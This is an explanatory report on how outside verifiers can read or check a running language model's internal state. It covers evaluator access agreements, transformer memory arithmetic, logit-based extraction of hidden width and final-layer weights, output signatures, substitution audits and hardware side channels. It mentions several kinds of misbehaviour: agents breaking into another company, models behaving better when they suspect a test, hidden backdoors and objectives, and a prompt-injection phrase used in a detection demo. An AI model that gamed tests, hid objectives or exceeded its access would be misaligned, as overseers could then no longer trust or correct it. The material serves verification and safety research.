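# Reading a running AI model's internal state without the host's cooperation

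## The verifier, the host and the state of a running model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes millions of intermediate numbers for each token, but the user receives only the text. Safety researchers also want the numbers because they can contain information missing from the text, such as a sign that the model has started to follow instructions a stranger planted in a document. The company that runs the model can copy the numbers with a little extra software. Getting them is much harder for anyone outside the company, and the difficulty depends on what the company allows and discloses.

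The verifier is the outside party that wants to check what a model is computing, or the device or software that party uses. The host owns or operates the machines and the software on which the model runs, and may be the model's developer or a cloud company. Cooperation covers anything the host must do or disclose for a check to work, from allowing a device on site to handing over the model itself. The verifier tries to read the model's internal state, meaning the numbers the model holds while it runs.

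### Evaluators on the host's terms

Most outside evaluators give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. This is black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs. Evaluators also often work in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, puts the time often needed at 20 or more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

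After that incident, the companies promised more access. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, "based on what each evaluation needs": model checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with staff. Checkpoints and source code together would give a verifier nearly everything it could ask for, but the individual agreements are much narrower.

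*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access OpenAI is giving Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, run some of their own tools on them, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff, supplies their devices and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about the internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access.

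Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, has six people inside OpenAI for four months under what *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the six get relevant code and datasets and records of training runs, and can query intermediate checkpoints. A query returns text but does not by itself return anything the model computed while producing it. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publicly explain how its access was limited.

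METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, is the clearest example of an evaluator being offered less access than it proposed. In October 2026 it published a proposal for how assessments of unreleased models should work. Mother Jones quotes a passage saying that independent experimenters would ideally have the codebase and infrastructure available to an employee with similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI's agreement gives METR samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In a footnote reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI concedes that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Goodfire's work comes closest to examining internal state, since its researchers will analyse model internals with their own interpretability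 platform. But that work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire acts partly as a contractor.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

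Anthropic had gone further a month earlier, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person METR team, including company hardware, office space and internal tools. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* both list model architecture among the things METR may not have, which matters for anyone who wants to read a model's state. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead says Anthropic can have METR redact certain architecture details before publication. Both accounts can be true, but Infobae's is closer to the company's wording on what employees may share. If Infobae is right, even an outside evaluator with employee-like access works without an official description of how the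 model is laid out.

### One step of inference

Llama 3.1 70B, whose configuration and weights Meta has published, illustrates what such a description contains and why a verifier would need it. The weights are the learned numbers that define a model. They stay fixed during inference, which is the running of a finished model to get answers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, works with vectors of 8,192 numbers and stores each number in 2 bytes.

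When a user sends a question, the software cuts it into tokens and looks each one up in a table with 128,256 entries. The entry is a vector of 8,192 numbers, and with it the token's residual stream begins. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the residual stream is the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. It works like a running total. Each layer makes two additions to it:

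x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(norm(x))

Here x is the residual stream of one token, and norm rescales it to a standard size.

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies the rescaled vector by three matrices of weights to get queries, keys and values. In Llama 3.1 70B there are 64 query heads, each with a query of 128 numbers, but only 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so that eight query heads share each set of keys and values. A head compares its query *q* with the key *k* of every token *j* up to the current one:

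a(j) = softmax over j of ( q · k(j) / √128 )

The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to one. The head then weights the value of each of those tokens by its share and adds up the results. One more matrix turns the results of the 64 heads back into a vector of 8,192 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 28,672 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 8,192.

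After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into 128,256 output scores, one for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure with the new token. All the numbers computed along the way for a particular input (queries, shares, residual streams, feed-forward results) are called activations.

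Attention for each new token uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. In such a model, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so its keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The software therefore stores them in the key-value cache, and the model reuses them when it produces the next token. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

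### What stays in memory and for how long

A running model's weights and key-value cache sit in accelerator memory, the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI chip. The model's published configuration is enough to calculate the size of each.

Each layer of Llama 3.1 70B has roughly 856 million weights, about 151 million for attention and 705 million for the feed-forward block. The 80 layers together have 68.5 billion. The table of tokens at the start and the matrix of output scores at the end add about 1.05 billion each, for a total of 70.6 billion weights, or about 141 GB at 2 bytes per weight. A host that uses accelerators with 80 GB of memory therefore has to split the model over at least two of them.

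For the key-value cache, one token needs a key and a value (2) in each layer (80) for each key-value head (8), with 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

At each layer, the residual stream of one token takes 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 16 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). A full record, with one copy after each of the 80 layers, would take 1.25 MiB per token.

| Data | Size in Llama 3.1 70B | How long it lasts |
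|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 141 GB | as long as the host serves the model |
| Key-value cache | 320 KiB per token; 40 GiB for the longest permitted text of 131,072 tokens | as long as the conversation is active, sometimes longer |
| Residual stream | 16 KiB per token and layer | until the next addition |
| Feed-forward activations | 56 KiB per token and layer, for one expanded vector | part of one layer's work |
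| Output scores | about 250 KiB per new token | until the software has picked a token |

The weights and the cache persist from one step to the next, and the software overwrites the rest within a step or soon after it. To produce one token, the machine must read practically all the weights once. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, reads its memory at up to about 3.35 TB a second, so two of them need at least 21 milliseconds to read 141 GB. With 80 layers, each version of the residual stream therefore lasts roughly a quarter of a millisecond before the next layer changes it. Stray copies may linger until the software reuses the space, but a verifier cannot count on them. Some activations barely reach accelerator memory, because current software usually computes the attention shares in the small working memory on the chip and never writes out the full table.

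This makes the key-value cache the most promising target for a verifier who reads memory from time to time. The cache holds information about every token of the conversation from every layer, but it does not hold the residual stream. In each layer, the model computes 2,048 numbers of keys and values for each token from 8,192 numbers, and nobody can reverse that calculation from one layer's cache alone. A verifier can instead recompute every activation, which is called replay, but this requires the weights and the list of tokens.

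### What the host can withhold

Different checks need different kinds of help, and a host can grant one kind and refuse another. One kind is physical presence, which means the host allows the verifier's people or devices to be where the machines are. Access to the host's offices may not provide this. Transluce's staff, for example, will sit at OpenAI with OpenAI's devices, but the accelerators that run a large model are usually in a data centre elsewhere.

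Someone who can get near the machines may still lack electrical or network access, meaning permission to put a meter on a power line, copy the traffic on a cable or plug in a device. A meter or traffic tap reveals system events, which are things a machine does that can be observed without understanding the model, such as its timing, power draw, memory traffic, network packets and program launches. A device inside the machine may also be able to read or write memory without going through the main processor, which is called direct memory access. Transluce's published terms cover models, transcripts and documents, but not electrical or network access.

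The verifier also needs decryption keys, because hosts commonly encrypt network traffic. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a program's memory from the machine's operator, also encrypts data while it is in use. Without a key, a verifier with a perfect copy of the encrypted data can learn how much data there was and when it moved, but not what it contained.

Even if the verifier can read the bytes, it doesn't know the memory layout, meaning where the software has put each matrix and each part of the cache, in what order and number format, and how it has divided them among the accelerators. The layout depends on the serving software and its settings, so it can differ between hosts running the same model. The architecture, which is separate from the layout, comprises the number of layers, the width, the number of heads and the other quantities used in the arithmetic above.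 These are public for Llama, but companies with closed models generally keep them secret, and the figure of 320 KiB per token could not have been calculated without them.

The weights are the largest single disclosure. With the weights and the architecture, a verifier can run the model on its own machines, feed it any input and record every activation. This is called white-box access, which means having a model's weights and activations, with enough description to use them. The weights are also what a developer has most reason to guard, because anyone who copies the 141 GB has the product.

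A host can export activations without sharing the weights by installing software that copies the activations as the model runs. This is the most convenient help for the verifier, and recent work suggests that it places little burden on the host.

### Reading activations with the host's help

Most companies and researchers who serve open models use an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and handles many users' requests at once. vLLM is one of the most popular. Its designers built it for speed, and its standard version offers little access to what the model computes on the way to an answer. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), an IBM Research talk at the machine learning conference ICML, presented a plug-in that provides this access.

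The operator first works out which parts of the model matter for the task, such as a few attention heads, and names them in a configuration file. While vLLM answers requests, the plug-in attaches to those parts and saves what they compute. A separate function analyses the saved numbers, or changes activations during the run to steer the answer. In one demonstration, the plug-in checks attention for signs of prompt injection, an attempt to take over the model with text such as "ignore previous commands". On an IBM model with 8 billion weights, a run took 1.060 seconds without the check and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of about 1%. Asking a language model to inspect the prompt separately brought the time to 1.153 seconds, 9% more than with no check. The plug-in can also export the model's representation of the last token from chosen layers. To do this, the standard engine has to use a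 feature meant for faster text generation.

These are the developers' own figures from a demonstration on a small model, and they don't cover a busy service with thousands of users, where the amount of data would matter. If a host of Llama 3.1 70B produced 1,000 tokens a second across all its users and exported the residual stream after every layer, it would have to move about 1.3 GB a second. Exporting a single layer would take only 16 MB a second. So a host would probably have to export only some layers, and the verifier would want to help choose them. Still, the talk makes it hard to argue that a willing host lacks the technical means to read activations.

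A plug-in can easily read the model's internal state because it runs inside the engine. The engine's code already has the address of every vector, the shape of every matrix and the number of the current layer, and it passes each result to the plug-in as soon as it is computed. A verifier outside the engine starts without this information or access to the results.

### Four tasks

An outsider has to solve several problems separately that the engine handles together. These include gaining access to the data, locating it, interpreting it and knowing that it is genuine.

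Access means getting bytes or events out of the machine, whether through a query, a power meter, a network tap or a device that reads memory. These methods differ in speed and completeness. A slow reader is enough for the weights, because they stay in place for as long as the host serves the model. Reading the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B requires a device that can capture 16 KiB within a fraction of a millisecond.

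To locate the data, the verifier has to work out which bytes hold it. An 80 GB accelerator has room for nearly five million 16 KiB blocks, and nothing in the bytes marks one of them as the residual stream after layer 40. Memory holds weights, cache, scratch space and leftover data side by side, and all of it looks like long rows of small numbers. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between raw bytes or events and the objects they represent. Disclosing the memory layout and architecture would close this part of the gap.

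Access to the engine does not solve the problem of interpreting the data either. Even if the verifier has the right 8,192 numbers, correctly labelled with their layer and token, the numbers have no built-in meaning. Training determined the role of each direction in that space, and no one, including the developer, wrote those roles down. Researchers usually approach this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Training a probe requires many examples of activations from the same model. IBM's check for prompt injection had a milder version of this requirement, because someone first had to find out which attention heads to watch.

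To know that the data is genuine, the verifier needs grounds to believe that the numbers come from the model that is actually answering users, on the inputs it received. Exported activations pass through the host's software before they reach the verifier, so the verifier is relying on the host's word unless something else links the numbers to the actual run. Hardware can provide part of that link through attestation, a signed statement about the software it has loaded. The host can provide another part through a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it. The embedded evaluators of 2026 have a different safeguard. They work among the host's staff for weeks or months, so a company that wanted to mislead them would need many employees to go along with it. This safeguard is stronger at Anthropic, where METR's team can talk to employees much as a colleague would,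 than at OpenAI, where Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list.

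## What a model's answers reveal about its internal state

Some companies' APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model, can return both text and the probabilities the model assigned to candidates for the next token. A verifier can use these probabilities to work out a small part of the internal state exactly. If the API returns only text, the verifier has to rely on statistics, mostly to test whether the answers come from the model the host has declared.

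### The last hidden vector

Call the model's final hidden vector h, its last matrix of weights W and the list of scores for possible next tokens y:

y = W h

In Llama 3.1 70B, h is the final residual stream after rescaling. It has 8,192 numbers, while y has 128,256 scores, so the scores cannot vary freely. Suppose a toy model has a width of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens, and scores h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. If h is (2, 5), the scores are 2, 5 and 7. Someone who sees only the scores, for many different prompts, will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and can conclude that the model computes all three from just two numbers.

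The same reasoning works for a real model. Put the scores from n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the hidden vectors behind them as the columns of a matrix H:

Q = W H

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a combination of the others. The number of rows in H equals the model's width, so the rank of Q cannot exceed that width. Once the verifier has collected more score lists than the width, the rank will normally equal it. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so researchers calculate the singular values and look for the point where they drop sharply. Singular values measure how far the data spreads in each independent direction.

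Two groups published this method in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested it first on six open models whose widths were already public. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of the six. They estimated 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, because at the model's usual precision its final vectors vary in only 757 directions.

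With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then measured the widths of five of its commercial models. OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct full lists of scores. Finding the width of ada (1,024) cost about $1 in queries. Babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536) cost about $2 each, and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

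The other group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), measured GPT-3.5 Turbo without such confirmation. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 score lists and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers like powers of two and because any corrupted outputs would have inflated the estimate. From that width they guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights per token. The guesses may be right, but OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two, since its babbage-002 model has a width of 1,536.

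After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the method, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder or more expensive to use. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by autumn 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave out log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. A verifier of a closed model therefore needs the host to switch this feature back on. The host can also make the model look wider than it is by modifying its last layer, so the verifier needs a reason to trust the measurement.

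### How much of the internal state comes back

A verifier who knows W, which is public for Llama, can also calculate h. Each score gives one equation, and h has 8,192 unknowns, so 8,192 suitable scores are enough and the other 120,000 can be used to check the result. If the API returns log-probabilities instead, the verifier needs one more, because each log-probability equals the score minus an unknown constant that is the same for every token. The result is the residual stream after the last layer, except for its length, which the model discards when it rescales the vector.

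If W is secret, the verifier can still recover it from the scores, but only up to an invertible matrix G of the same width as the model:

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

The scores are the same for any choice of G, so the verifier recovers W G instead of W and G⁻¹h instead of h. Carlini and colleagues recovered W up to this change of coordinates, at a cost of $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The verifier can still use the scrambled vectors, for example to train a linear probe, which works as well on them as on the originals because a change of coordinates doesn't affect which examples a flat boundary can separate. But the verifier cannot compare its coordinates with the developer's, or with those of another verifier who chose a different G.

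However, this gain is modest. The verifier can calculate h from the scores and the scores from h, so the vector contains no information that the scores lacked. It is also only the last of the 80 versions of the residual stream that Llama 3.1 70B computes for each token. A safety researcher who wants to know whether the model recognised a planted instruction would usually look in the middle layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear.

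### A signature in the scores

The last layer also confines a model's score lists to a thin slice of all possible score lists. Two models almost never share the same slice, so a verifier can recognise a model by its scores. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) found that scores from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's slice but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. A verifier can also use the slice to infer what the host has updated. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the slice stays the same, the host has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the slice changes too, the host has retrained the last layer.

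A forger can imitate the slice, though, by collecting enough scores and producing new ones that fit. The 2025 paper therefore uses a second constraint. The rescaling before the last layer gives every vector the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches and rotates into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. The verifier needs only one list of scores, and checks it by reversing this transformation and seeing whether the resulting vector has the right length. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models (Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss), after adjusting each model's scores to fit the other models' slices. The scores were always closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The researchers could also tell the final Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

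Forging the ellipse is much harder than forging the slice. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 70B, a forger would need about 33.6 million score lists, which would cost over $16 million at the API prices the researchers assumed. Fitting the ellipse to them with the researchers' algorithm would then take thousands of years. These estimates assume that a forger must first find the ellipse, which nobody has proved, according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026). That paper builds a similar signature from the order in which a model ranks its tokens, and it leaves open, for both signatures, whether someone could forge individual outputs without the parameters.

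This check requires a good deal of cooperation. The verifier needs the log-probabilities and either the last layer's parameters or a trusted third party that holds them, as the 2025 paper proposes. The ellipse also depends only on the last layer, so a host could retrain only the other layers and the scores would still lie on the same ellipse. The signature is therefore good evidence of where a list of scores came from, but weak evidence that the model behind it is unchanged.

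### What no number of answers can settle

Even someone who knew a model's answer to every possible question would not know how the model computes them. ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. Here are two tiny networks with one hidden value each:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x)

g(x) = 2 · ReLU(3x)

For any positive x, both networks return 6x. At x = 1, both return 6, but the hidden value is 2 in the first network and 3 in the second. A verifier cannot distinguish the networks by querying them, and so cannot learn from their answers which hidden value the machine is holding.

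Transformers have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues proved that rotating all the vectors in a transformer's residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves its scores exactly the same.

In both of these cases the hidden values at least carry the same information in a different form. A third network is more troubling:

k(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 100)

The function k agrees with f for every x up to 100, but at x = 101, f returns 606 and k returns 607. A verifier who tries a thousand values between 0 and 100 will find no difference, although k contains an extra part that changes its output for larger inputs. Language models accept so many inputs that a verifier can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions,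 whoever trains a model can hide a behaviour in it that no feasible amount of querying will reveal.

A verifier can still use answers to show that a host is not running the declared model, because two models that give clearly different answers to the same questions must have different activations in at least one layer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact and reports that, in its experiments, the differences typically appear only in late layers. Matching answers are weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the test.

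### Testing which model answered

A verifier who is confident that the host serves an open model such as Llama can replay the run on its own copy and read the internal state there. A test that identifies the model from its text alone would therefore help the verifier read the whole internal state.

Researchers developed these tests mainly because companies that sell access to open models can save money by serving a smaller or compressed version under the original name. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers to the same prompts from a company's API and from a trusted copy of the model. They then use a statistical measure of the distance between the two sets of answers to decide whether both could have come from the same model. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, so it caught a typical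 alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (access points) for four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

The eleven companies were not necessarily cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the distance between two instances of the same model can be quite large, even at a reputable provider, because different inference software produces slightly different text. The test also missed real changes. When the researchers compressed smaller models by storing their weights with fewer bits, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about what one would get by raising the alarm at random one time in twenty.

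A host may also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes this risk and proposes a test meant to withstand it. For each prompt, the verifier gets one answer from the API and generates several with its own copy of the model. It then scores all the answers and records where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from top to bottom.

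Honest hosts create another difficulty, because they don't all run a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures (the setting that makes answers more or less random), penalise repetition or add hidden instructions, usually without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such choices from substitution. The verifier runs the claimed model over each returned answer and calculates how surprising the answer is:

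z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over the tokens of the answer. For each token, s is its surprise under the claimed model (the negative logarithm of its probability), and H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise the model would produce at that point. An ordinary answer has a z near zero. A change of temperature or a hidden instruction tends to shift z for all the answers together, so the verifier first finds the single temperature that brings the batch's z values closest to zero. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and compares that count with the counts for the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

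An audit takes 200 requests, with one answer per prompt. It costs less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on one accelerator. The researchers ran it on 26 endpoints that they took to be honest, for the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at every one. They also simulated hosts that send only some of the requests to another model. The probability that the audit detects this depends heavily on the substitute:

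| Claimed model and type of request | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers, fixed settings | previous release, from an outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, longer answers, default settings | previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, longer answers, default settings | previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
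| Qwen3.8-27B, longer answers, default settings | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, longer answers, default settings | a cheaper Gemma model | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The substitute in the third row is the same model as in the second, but it came from the developer's own platform, and the audit missed it almost completely. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help when the host replaced 10% of the answers. A verifier therefore cannot assume that a test that works against one version of a substitute will work against another.

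The false-alarm figures also have a weakness. The researchers judged which endpoints were honest from the providers' descriptions and a short check of how they handled settings. Nobody verified what those endpoints were running, so a dishonest one may be among the 26. The researchers also excluded ten endpoints that used heavily compressed weights, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature, though a verifier may well have to audit such hosts. The two earlier text-based tests caught nothing when given the same number of requests and calibrated for the same range of honest settings, but the researchers had adapted both tests themselves.

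All the tests so far require the verifier to run the claimed model, which rules out closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead takes its reference from an endpoint that the verifier trusts. It tests relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models, and covers 16 models from 10 families, including Claude and GPT. This method works when the developer is honest and the reseller is in doubt, but the verifier has no independent reference when the developer is the host under examination.

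A verifier who sees only the text of a model's answers can still detect that the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for prompts at which the model's two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. Even a slight change in the model is enough to shift which token it favours, so repeating these prompts from time to time reveals the change. The researchers report that the method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier ones. But it doesn't show what changed, and it can't detect a model that was the wrong one from the start.

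The choice of questions can matter more than their number. *Trust from afar*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, examines how many queries a verifier needs to detect altered versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One simulated host switched between models and passed a test made of repeated tokens, but a single query from a mixed set exposed it. A model with a backdoor passed every ordinary set of questions. A single query exposed it when the questions took the trigger into account, but a verifier rarely knows what the trigger might be. The paper also concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out the host switching models during the audit, and proposes using a cryptographic proof to tie each answer to a committed model.

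So a verifier can only partly rely on replay to recover a model's activations. If a host of Llama passes an audit of 200 requests, the verifier learns something about the batch but little about whether the genuine model wrote the particular answer whose activations it wants to recompute. It also needs the exact list of tokens the model received, including any hidden instructions the host placed before the user's question. Without the full list, it will compute the right model's activations on the wrong input. The verifier could check its replay if the host supplied compact fingerprints of its activations, but this is a form of cooperation.

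### Asking the model about itself

A verifier could also ask the model what it is computing, but the reply is another output. Training shapes the answers the model tends to give about itself, whether or not they match its activations. Two models as different inside as f and g could produce identical descriptions of themselves.

Self-reports can still contain some information. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the company's strongest model at the time, named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It almost never claimed to notice anything when the researchers had injected nothing.

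With rates like these, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that some unusual concept is active in the model, and the model detects it 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A yes would prove that the concept is active, but a no would only lower the probability to about 44%. The experiment measured these rates by writing a known concept into the activations, which requires white-box access. An outsider who can only ask questions therefore cannot find out how reliable the answers are for the model and concept in question.

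Asking a model whether it is being tested can produce many false alarms. Researchers often want to know whether a model believes this, because it might then behave better than usual. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Concept Poisoning: Probing LLMs without Probes*, a researcher who compares methods for detecting this belief says that asking directly suggests the idea to the model. The commenter reports that DeepSeek's R1 labelled 70–80% of the real-world prompts in one dataset as tests. This figure is informal and second-hand, but it fits how language models work, since the question becomes part of the input and changes the state it is meant to measure. The commenter has had better results by letting the model answer the prompt first and then asking what the user's motive was, without mentioning tests. A second model then checks the reply for signs that the first suspected a test.

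### Whether answers are enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. Auditors limited to queries can only look for failures by trial and error, and they cannot study the parts of a system separately. If they also have the weights, they can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, examine activations, and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper also calls for giving auditors documentation, code and information about the training data.

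A model's answers are weakest as evidence for claims that something is absent, such as a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever someone tests it will leave the same record of answers as a model without one. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, surveyed 21 legal and policy instruments and found that many call for evidence about such properties, while outside verifiers routinely get only behavioural access.

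But for many other audit questions, the same two authors accept behavioural tests. If the question is whether a model can do something dangerous, one success shows that it can, whatever happened inside the model. Answers are also sufficient for measuring bias or robustness within stated limits. If a verifier draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send and finds no failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one such prompt in a thousand. The bound holds only for prompts like those users send, and only if the model treats the test like ordinary use. It does not rule out a failure that a rare phrase triggers.

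Activations do not automatically supply what a model's answers lack, either. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-positive rate. On a service that gives a million honest answers a day, that rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. The probes also required activations and labelled examples, which outside verifiers rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu think that methods for interpreting a model's internals are not yet mature enough to fill this gap alone, and propose adding them to the voluntary arrangements that evaluators already have with companies. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also want outside evaluators to look at model internals. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, they treat the security of remote access as the main practical problem, because it has to protect the evaluators as well as the developer's secrets.

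The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides can agree that a verifier should use queries to establish what a model can do and how often it fails on ordinary inputs. A verifier with only black-box access can establish little about what the model would do under untested conditions or why it gave an answer.

Every answer reaches the verifier through the host, which can add instructions before the prompt, filter the reply, alter the reported probabilities or pass the request to another model. Anchuri and colleagues give the example of a company that serves a biased model to its users and an unbiased one to its auditors. A verifier can make this harder by sending ordinary-looking questions from ordinary customer accounts, so that the host doesn't know which requests to treat differently. Evaluators who work inside a company on its own devices, as Transluce's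 staff will at OpenAI, cannot disguise their requests this way. Text is also the part of the output that a host can most easily control, whereas the sizes and arrival times of the packets carrying it depend on the machine's work.

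## What timing, power and traffic reveal

While a model answers, its accelerators draw current, read memory, run a series of small programs and exchange data, and the server sends packets to the user. A verifier can often use these events to work out how large the model is and what kind of job the machine is doing. They reveal much less about what the model computes when it processes a particular text.

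### The events and where to measure them

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a small, tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each accelerator and check its work against agreed rules. They list five sources of data for it: the contents of memory, the instructions the accelerator receives, network traffic, performance counters and power. Reading memory requires a device with access to it. The table below lists the events a verifier can record without such a device, and adds the packets sent between the server and the user.

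| Event | Where the verifier measures it | What it can learn | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or current | the supply cable of one accelerator, a rack, or the whole site | how much work the machine does, and in what rhythm | its own meter, and the seal on it |
| Performance counters | inside the accelerator | number of operations, use of memory and links | the chip and software that report the counts |
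| Program launches | the commands that the main processor sends to the accelerator | which calculations run, in what order, on what sizes of matrix | that the accelerator runs what it receives |
| Memory traffic | counters at the accelerator's memory | bytes read and written per second | the chip and software that report the counts |
| Traffic between chips | links inside a server, cables between servers | number, size and timing of exchanges, and the data if nobody encrypts it | that the chips have no other links |
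| Packets to users | any point on the network path | size, direction and arrival time | that it can tell where each conversation starts and ends |

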